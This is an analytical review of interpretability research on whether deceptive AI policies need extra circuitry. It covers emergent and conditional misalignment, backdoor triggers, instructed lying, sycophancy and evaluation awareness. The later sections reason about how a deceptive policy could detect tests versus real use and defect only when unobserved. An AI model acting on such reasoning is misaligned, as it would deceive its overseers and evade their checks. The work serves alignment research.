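Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the name circuit in GPT-2 Small on prompts where its supposed method should fail. The method discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. They added a sentence that repeated the other name, so both names occurred twice. The model still preferred the right name about 89 per cent of the time.

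They then looked for the circuits that handle the altered prompts:

| Prompt | Heads | Connections | Share of connections also in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 110 | 100% |
| Other name occurs twice | 26 | 120 | 92% |
| Other name occurs three times | 26 | 130 | 85% |

The circuits reuse all 26 heads, and each extra mention of the name adds ten connections. These connections run from a new position in the text into existing heads, and a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the network may not have needed any new weights. A connection in these diagrams represents a route that information takes on a certain kind of prompt, so counting connections can overstate the added complexity.

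The study also shows how ablation can distort a result. On the altered prompts, the original circuit outperformed the whole model. When the other name appeared three times, the circuit's preference for the right answer was 2.6 times as strong as the model's. The researchers traced this to their own test, which ablated everything outside the circuit and so blocked information about the other name's repetitions from reaching the heads that detect duplicates. The circuit could suppress only the wrong name, so it succeeded for a reason that doesn't apply to the full model.

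### Whether overlap predicts what a model can do

If a model solves "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two" with the same components, it should be about equally good at both. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used attribution patching to find the top 1 per cent of neurons for arithmetic in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. They measured the overlap between these sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either.

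| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeral circuit | Share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

The last column follows from the index $J$, because two sets of equal size share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members. Two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is well above chance.

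Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), though the trend in Italian was not statistically significant. The circuit also helped predict which individual problems a model would solve. Models almost always failed problems in words that barely engaged the numeral circuit, and they often solved those that did engage it, though they could still fail for other reasons. Patching the circuit directly gave similar results, so the findings don't depend on the approximation in attribution patching.

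This gives some support to amortization. Models seldom seem to have a second, equally good arithmetic mechanism for words, so they either use the existing one or do badly. But three-quarters of the top neurons for English differ from those for numerals. These other neurons might translate words into a form that the shared neurons can use, which would make them part of the added complexity of connecting to the shared mechanism. They might also do some arithmetic themselves. de Varda and colleagues caution that their method shows which neurons two formats engage but not what those neurons compute.

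Tasks that seem similar can also use different circuits. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits for arithmetic and language in five models. One task was to name the operation that comes first in "6 + 2 * 5", and another was to find the head word of a phrase in a short sentence. Both involve working out a structure, but neither circuit could do the other's task.

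More surprisingly, the circuit for calculating an answer could not fully handle naming the first operation, and the circuit for naming the operation could not fully handle the calculation. A person would need to know the order of operations to calculate the answer. The researchers suspect that the models use another method, perhaps combining memorised results and rules of thumb. A network may therefore use different mechanisms for two tasks even when one seems to be a step in the other.

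Low overlap between two tasks' circuits doesn't prove that the circuits are independent. Kisako and colleagues measured both the share of connections that circuits had in common and how well one task's circuit could perform another task, and the two measures sometimes disagreed. They suggest that a few important connections may support several tasks, in which case counting shared connections gives those few too little weight.

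### Shared reasoning or shared answers

Two tasks may share components only because both end in the same kind of answer. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, long strings of the letters B and C followed by a yes-or-no prompt. They identified eight attention heads through which the letter counts affected the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then gave the model 16 reports in ordinary English, some implying that an item was open and others that it was closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other.

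Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating eight heads chosen on the report task lowered it by 15.2 points. So the heads found with letters affect decisions about English text. But Li and colleagues point out that the heads might weigh evidence in both tasks or simply help to write "yes" or "no" in both.

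Some of their other results suggest that the answer words matter. They took heads selected with the answers "various" and "successful" and tested them with other pairs. Ablating these heads removed 77 per cent of the effect of the letter counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38 per cent when they were "cat" and "dog". Heads that only weighed evidence should be less sensitive to the choice of words. Intervening on selected heads at the positions of the letters had almost no effect, whereas intervening at the end of the prompt had a large one. That doesn't settle the question, since a head can collect evidence from earlier text at the final position.

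The same ambiguity affects comparisons of honest and deceptive answers. A model may use the same heads to produce the word "yes" in both cases, even if the reasoning behind the two answers has little in common.

### When most heads overlap and most of the cost does not

A high overlap in heads can be misleading. Suppose each head takes 100 bits to describe and each connection takes 20, which is enough to pick out one of about a million pairs of components. An ordinary planning task and a task that requires reasoning about training each use ten heads and 30 connections, so each circuit takes 1,600 bits to describe by itself.

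If the circuits share eight heads, the overlap is 80 per cent, and one might guess that the second task adds 20 per cent of 1,600 bits, or 320. But suppose they share only six of their connections. The second task then needs two new heads and 24 new connections:

$$2 \times 100 + 24 \times 20 = 200 + 480 = 680 \text{ bits}.$$

Connections account for 71 per cent of this added complexity, which is more than twice the guess. Another task that shared five of its ten heads and needed ten new connections would add $500 + 200 = 700$ bits. The two tasks add almost the same complexity, although the first shares 80 per cent of its heads and the second shares 50.

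In a transformer, the connections between heads are encoded in the heads' own weights. One head influences another when it writes to the residual stream in a direction that the other reads from. Adding a connection can therefore require changing the weights inside heads that both tasks use. A study that counts each head as either shared or not would miss those changes.

### Networks whose connections researchers can count

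One solution is to train networks with so few connections that researchers can count them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each connection is a single nonzero weight, so counting the connections also counts the nonzero weights.

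One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, which are among the 41 that link its four main components to the rest of the network. The other 32 may serve other tasks. In this circuit, researchers can count the connections a component uses for one task separately from its other connections.

We can convert these connections into bits. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying which ones they are takes about

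$$\log_2 1000 + \log_2 e \approx 11.4$$

bits per nonzero weight. Storing each weight's value to a precision of 8 bits raises this to 19.4 bits, so nine connections take about 175 bits. Three take about 58, which is already more than the 50 bits that Carlsmith estimates a simpler goal could save at most. In such a network, a deceptive policy would lose that advantage if it needed just three connections that an aligned policy did not.

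Ordinary networks may differ greatly from sparse ones. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one of similar overall accuracy and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller for the same task performance. Their training method strictly limits the number of nonzero weights, which favours solutions with fewer connections, while ordinary training has no such limit. Sparse networks also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models.

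Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split each weight matrix of an ordinary language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up approximately to the original matrix. Each piece reads from one direction in the activations and writes to another. The model uses about 10,000 pieces in all, but only about 205, or 2 per cent, at a typical position in the text.

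The researchers also made an edit that gives a rough idea of how much extra description a change in behavior needs. Several pieces respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. The researchers changed the direction in which one of these pieces writes, which made the model much more likely to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This replaced 768 numbers, but the edit can be described much more briefly given the list of pieces and the model's vocabulary. It takes about 13 bits to choose one of 10,000 pieces, 16 to choose one of roughly 50,000 output tokens, and a few more to set the strength.

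The edit takes so few bits because the network already had a detector for emoticons and a representation of the letter "o". A simple goal connected to an existing planner might take similarly few bits to describe. However, gradient descent doesn't choose from a list of components, so a 30-bit description doesn't mean that training would find the change easily. The edit also had more side effects than conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples, which achieved the same behaviour.

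### Why the counts vary

A behaviour can have more than one valid circuit. Suppose either head A or head B can supply a signal that head C needs, so ablating just one of them has no effect. A search for a small circuit might return A and C for one task and B and C for another, although the network does the same thing in both. The two circuits would then share one head out of three, but they would overlap completely if the search had returned A both times. Li and colleagues found some variation of this kind when they repeated their selection on different random orderings of the letters. Two of the resulting sets of heads had a Jaccard index of only 5/9.

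The size of a circuit also depends on how strict the test is. In a study of how their model closes an angle bracket, Bushnaq and colleagues first used a lenient test, removing every piece that seemed unimportant at once, and found that 14 pieces were enough. But removing all those pieces together can hide mechanisms whose effects cancel out. A stricter test looks for the combination of partial removals that does the most damage, and the 14-piece circuit failed it completely. For a closely related prediction, a circuit selected with the stricter test had 162 pieces. The results can differ even for a whole layer. Ablating one layer's attention output in the full model cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, but removing it made no difference under the lenient test.

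Measured overlap also depends on the cutoff for including neurons in a circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that models use for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. As the circuits grow to include more neurons, the overlap among the three rises and then falls. The study interprets the peak as evidence of a compact shared core surrounded by neurons specific to each format. Two studies with different cutoffs could therefore report very different amounts of sharing for the same network.

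The choice of unit matters just as much. Attention heads are easy to count, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces that control attention usually span several heads. In their model, for example, one head mostly attends to the previous word, but the pieces responsible for this behaviour also act through other heads in the same layer. Two tasks could therefore use all the same heads and still depend on different pieces within them. There is also no natural size for a piece. An earlier method of this kind, described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), has a setting that controls how finely it divides the weights. When this is set to zero, everything merges into one component, and any two tasks overlap completely.

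Finally, one component can serve several tasks. Even in the sparse networks, Gao and colleagues found concepts that were spread over several nodes, which also contributed to other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can contribute differently to many circuits. Suppose one weight helps a network both plan a route and predict what its developers will reward. Removing the weight to measure how much complexity the second ability adds would also damage the first, so, as in Uhlig's Boolean circuits, the weight's complexity can't be divided between the two.

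## What is shared and what is added in models that lie or misbehave

Circuit studies show which parts two tasks share, but not which of two solutions a network will learn when either would work. Some experiments on misbehaving language models come closer to answering that question. One compares a general bad trait with the same trait shown only under a certain condition. A deceptive policy also needs a condition, because it has to act differently once it judges that nobody can correct it.

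### Bad advice in one field or in all of them

Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) investigates why models learn such a broad trait from narrow data.

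They had GPT-4o write ordinary questions on a topic, each with a subtly wrong answer, and fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the results. Every model they tested became misaligned. They then tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, which was surprisingly difficult. When they mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, the model became broadly misaligned even when only one example in six was bad. With a smaller share of bad examples, it didn't properly learn either broad misalignment or giving bad medical advice.

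A penalty on changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine worked. While the model trained on bad medical advice, the penalty measured how far its output probabilities on other subjects had moved from those of the original chat model, and pushed them back.

| Training data | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | About 60% | About 40% |
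| The same advice diluted 1 to 12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with the penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

So the network could represent the narrow solution but did not learn it without the penalty. To find out why, Soligo and colleagues trained both solutions in three forms at the middle layer of a 48-layer model. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the activations. The other two were low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to frozen weights, with ranks 1 and 32.

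They first rescaled each learned change and measured its loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller weight norm, so it was more efficient by that measure. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's.

They also disturbed each solution $x$ with noise $y$ at right angles to it:

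$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for instance, the result keeps 80 per cent of the original change and adds 60 per cent noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster than the general solution's in all three forms. When the researchers removed the penalty from a model that had already learned the narrow solution and kept training, the model went back to the general one.

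The comparison between aligned and deceptive policies assumes that both score equally, but here the general solution fits the training data better. Its success could therefore be due to that better fit rather than a preference for simple solutions.

### What a condition costs

The explanation that Soligo and colleagues favour is that a chat model already has an efficient representation of misaligned behaviour. Training on bad advice only has to turn it up. A narrowly misaligned model uses the same kind of behaviour but must also restrict it to medical questions. In the terms of the accounting,

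$$\text{general} = S + t, \qquad \text{narrow} = S + t + c,$$

where $S$ is what the model already contains, $t$ is the cost of turning the trait up and $c$ is the cost of the condition. The model can already recognise a medical question, so $c$ consists mainly of the connection between that recognition and the trait.

The steering vectors show that a connection can be harder to implement even when it needs no extra parameters. The narrow and general vectors each have 5,120 numbers, the same as the model's activations at each position. The model adds the same vector whatever the question, so a condition can come only from how later layers respond to it. The narrow vector therefore has to point in a direction that those layers treat differently in medical conversations, and the best one available was longer and more fragile than the general vector.

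In a discussion of the result, one of the researchers suggested that the general solution also has the lower loss because the condition can misfire. If the model treats a medical question as an ordinary one, it gives the bad answer a tiny probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word of the training answer, so a confident mistake like this raises it sharply.

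Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.6 when the condition works and 0.001 when it misfires, for losses of 0.51 and 6.91. If it misfires on 5 per cent of questions, its average loss is

$$0.95 \times 0.51 + 0.05 \times 6.91 \approx 0.83.$$

The narrow model is better on 95 questions out of 100 but worse overall. With these invented numbers, it would be better overall only if it misfired on fewer than about 3 per cent of questions. The researcher presented this as a possible mechanism that the team had not yet tested.

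Every question in the bad-advice data is medical, so training on those data does not penalise a model for applying the trait too widely. The condition can therefore misfire even though, as a commenter noted, models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. If the condition accepts more and more questions, it eventually stops restricting the trait, and the result is the general solution.

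The commenter also suggested that a policy with more parts performs badly for longer during training, so a simpler policy may score better for much of that time. In another commenter's experience, changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary rule such as "answer well only when given this password". A personality change is the same on every input, while a rule requires the model to learn how its output should depend on the input.

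That commenter noted an exception that matters for deception, which is that a personality can have conditional effects. A model whose only goal is to do well in training might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones, with no separate rule for when to cheat. A deceptive policy might likewise work out when to defect from one fixed goal. It would then need extra reasoning, as does the coin-collector whose goal is to get stamps.

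Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they did not test whether the measures predict what a new model will learn, and that they ran no pretraining experiments to explain where the general trait comes from. Prediction is hard here, since *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to anticipate emergent misalignment.

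Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues provide some independent support for the ranking in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They looked for other solutions by varying the learning rate during fine-tuning. For one combination of model and subject, they tried 29 learning-rate schedules and report none that matched the usual training loss while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. They acknowledge that the schedules may all have led to much the same solution.

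### What misaligned models have in common

If training on different kinds of bad data amplifies the same existing trait, the resulting models should change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing one model's direction from another also made the second model behave better.

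*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found a similar pattern in the weights. The weight changes from different harmful datasets point in similar directions and lie in overlapping subspaces. Models made by blending two sets of changes remained coherent and broadly misaligned, which suggests the two datasets had led to variants of one solution.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. Two random sets of five would share fewer than 0.1 heads on average.

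They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Bad advice in training | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, but between 11 and 23 per cent were still misaligned, so other components also carry the trait. The test used only nine prompts. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the output of the three shared heads from one model to another, it reproduced between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect of the second model's own heads, so the heads have similar effects in the three models.

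The changes could still be similar because all three datasets happen to build the same trait. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the trait is present before such training. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same responses to read twice, first with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and then with one that described the speaker as careful. The difference in activations defined a small subspace, and the subspaces from four unrelated topics overlapped about 650 times as much as random subspaces.

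Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model already has. However, Nadaf started from a model that had already had alignment training, so the subspace may come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

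The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. That fits the idea that narrow and general misalignment both need the shared trait, but it doesn't show whether anything separates them. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them by zeroing, before fine-tuning, a sparse set of weights that one kind of bad advice relied on and ordinary tasks did not. The fine-tuned models gave far fewer misaligned answers outside the training subject but still learned the bad advice within it. Zeroing weights chosen using one subject usually worked for another too. A model can apparently learn narrow bad advice in a way that depends less on the shared trait.

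### How general the shared trait is

The studies by Haseeb and Tahir and by Orgad and colleagues both use requests for advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this shared format accounts for much of the agreement. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the misalignment directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. In a Qwen model, rewriting the same medical content as code gave a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original direction.

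Removing the wrong direction could make a model give more misaligned answers. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. This conflicts with the claim that all misaligned models share one direction, but not with the weaker claim that each model reuses something it already had.

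Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model behaved worse on test prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data. They measured distance in the original model's activations and found an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and the severity of the answers. The "general" solution is therefore already partly conditional. A model gets this loose condition from the way it represents its inputs, without having to learn a rule, and only a sharper boundary would add complexity.

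*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of these results depend on accidents of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures of misalignment. The simplest change that fine-tuning can make to a model may thus involve a surface feature that nobody meant to teach, so it is risky to use a single dataset to estimate how much complexity a trait adds.

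### When the training data require a condition

Models in these experiments learn a general trait partly because it never raises their loss on the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. A broadly misaligned model would do badly on the conversations. The paper then tested the models on general questions, with and without a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string.

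| Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions (up to 90% insecure code) | Misaligned, Python format (20% insecure code) | Misaligned, Python format (90% insecure code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Both models had learned the condition, and the same thing happened when the good and bad examples looked alike. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when somebody said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Code-like prompts could also bring out misalignment that remained after further training on up to 10,000 good conversations.

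These results seem to conflict with the failure of mixing in Soligo and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may find conditions easier to learn than the smaller open models did, or Python code may be an easier cue than medicine. Either way, models learned a condition when it improved their score, despite its added complexity.

The models often learned a looser condition for misbehaving than the one in the training data. Some had been trained with a prompt that presented the bad behaviour as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Afterwards, harmless prompts of a similar form could trigger misalignment, even prompts with the opposite meaning. Training had not required the models to distinguish these prompts from the one used in training.

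### The condition a deceptive policy needs

If developers observe and grade every training episode, the experiments of Soligo and colleagues suggest that a deceptive policy is at a disadvantage, because its condition for misbehaving is an extra part and it loses points whenever that part wrongly indicates that nobody is watching. The results of Dubiński and colleagues are relevant when the reward varies between episodes. If graders reward cheating in some recognisable kind of episode and punish it in others, a model that learns to cheat only in that kind scores higher than one that always behaves well. But such a model may only have learned when cheating is rewarded, without having any longer-term goal.

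The deceptive policy's condition adds less complexity if the network can already tell tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models represent the difference between evaluation and deployment without being explicitly trained to. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Their probe was the average difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt says the model is talking to a real user and the other says it is talking to an AI evaluator.

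In every model, a probe on the best layer separated benchmark questions from real users' conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe correctly orders a random pair with one example of each kind, so guessing would score 0.5. In the Olmo models, which have public checkpoints from each stage of training, the distinction was present after pretraining alone. Fine-tuning strengthened it, and later stages barely changed its direction.

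The distinction comes from pretraining, so an aligned policy could also contain and use it, like the sandbox detector in the earlier example. The deceptive policy would then need extra complexity only to connect the distinction to a decision about how to behave.

There are reasons not to subtract the full complexity. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) notes that a probe shows researchers can read a signal from the activations, but doesn't show that the model uses it. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between the probe's score on a prompt and whether the model mentioned being tested. But adding the probe's direction to the activations made models mention being tested more often, so the direction can affect what they write. Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in style and subject, and a probe might pick up those differences.

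The signal also has to be accurate enough. A deceptive policy can avoid mistakes in training by treating almost everything as a test, but it then misses most of its chances to defect. Suppose the signal's values for tests and for real use follow normal curves of equal width, and the policy accepts one mistake in 1,000 tests. It would recognise only about 1 per cent of real situations with an AUROC of 0.7, and about 58 per cent with 0.99. A network might do better than the 0.7 scored by a probe built on 16 pairs, but the deceptive policy may have to add the better detector. If it adds nothing and never defects, it behaves exactly like an aligned policy.

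### Models that lie on instruction

Other researchers have looked inside models while they lie or respond to a hidden trigger. In all of these studies, someone had instructed or trained the model to do so. The results are evidence about how much machinery such behaviour adds to a model that already has it, but not about whether training would produce it rather than honesty.

The lying itself seems to depend on few components. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to lie and found 46 attention heads, in five layers, through which it could be made to answer honestly again. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) silenced only 12 of the 1,024 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When told to lie, the model then gave false answers about as rarely as it did by mistake when answering normally, so it evidently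 did not need those 12 heads to answer these questions honestly.

Huan and colleagues also found that lying took extra computation, which the model did at token positions it processes anyway. These positions hold the few formatting tokens between the question and the answer that mark whose turn it is in a chat. When the model had been told to lie, its middle layers were already forming candidate falsehoods there, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. The model gathered the subject of the question and the instruction to lie at these positions in around layers 10 to 12, then used the result at the last position in around layer 13. The researchers did not see this pattern when the model told the truth.

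Lying also shares machinery with honest judgement. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Pandey made three rankings of the attention heads in each model, by how much their output changed between true and false statements, between users who were right and users who were wrong, and between honest answers and instructed lies. By chance, the top heads in any two rankings would have about one head in common.

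| Model | Heads | Length of each top list | In both lists: sycophancy and judging facts | In both lists: sycophancy and lying on instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1,024 | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 51 | 26 |

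Pandey concludes that the same attention heads detect that a statement is false whether the model is judging it or agreeing with it. A sycophantic model would then detect the error with the same heads as an honest one and add only whatever overrides that detection. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent, as one would expect if they help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user.

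Yet the model's accuracy in judging facts only rose from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads are active when the model judges facts, but it doesn't need them, so their complexity doesn't simply cancel out in the comparison. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also stayed the same, but at 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

Some overlap in attention heads is also not specific to related tasks, since unrelated ones such as judging sentiment shared four to seven times as many top heads as chance would predict. When models agreed with users' opinions on contested questions, they used many of the same heads but wrote to the residual stream in a nearly perpendicular direction, a difference that counting shared heads would again miss.

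### Models with a trained-in trigger

A trigger is a pure example of a condition. The Gaperon language models, trained mostly on English and French, contain a harmless trigger that their developers planted during pretraining. When a particular sequence of three Latin words follows an English text, the models continue in French, and a different sequence makes them switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten heads that respond most to the trigger with the ten that normally matter most for choosing the output language. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two sets shared three to six heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43), while random sets would rarely share even one. They conclude that the trigger uses the model's existing language circuits instead of forming its own.

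The trigger still adds something. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in three stages:

- About ten heads in the early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect.
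- The signal passes through the middle layers in a form that probes for French don't detect. They classify the text as English until near the end.
- The neurons in the last layer turn the signal into a preference for French words, which accounts for about 63 per cent of the effect. They treat it just as they treat the signal from ordinary French text.

Only the last of these is clearly shared with normal behaviour. The condition adds the detector and the hidden signal, which together amount to far less than a second ability to write French.

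The model also learned a looser condition than the one its developers planted. The trigger words worked 98.9 per cent of the time in the right order, at least 96 per cent in four of the other five orders, and 70 per cent when they were completely reversed. As with inoculation prompts, training had not required the stricter rule.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) divided the trigger's effect more finely with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but had little influence on the output. Others, in the residual stream, passed the trigger's effect on to the output. In the best runs, removing a selected group of these cut the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points, and activating one made 95 per cent of ordinary English prompts continue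 in French. A third group tracked the output language after the switch. The condition and its connection to the behaviour were thus separate enough to find and change, as listing a policy's parts requires.

A deceptive policy's condition would be harder to recognize than a fixed phrase, because many different situations can be unobserved. The policy would also need a reason to act on the condition, whereas switching to French involves no goal and a model that lies on instruction takes its goal from the prompt.

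*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) examined whether models pursue such a goal when they deceive. The information available to the listener, the model's assigned persona and the objectives in the prompt all causally affected how strongly the model preferred to conceal. But a persona told to maximise profit still increased concealment when concealment worked against profit. The model appeared to pursue a goal only when the goal and the persona called for the same behaviour. Comparing such a model's internals on honest and deceptive answers could therefore measure what the model needs to play a deceptive character, which may be much less than a policy needs to reason from a long-term goal to good behaviour in training.
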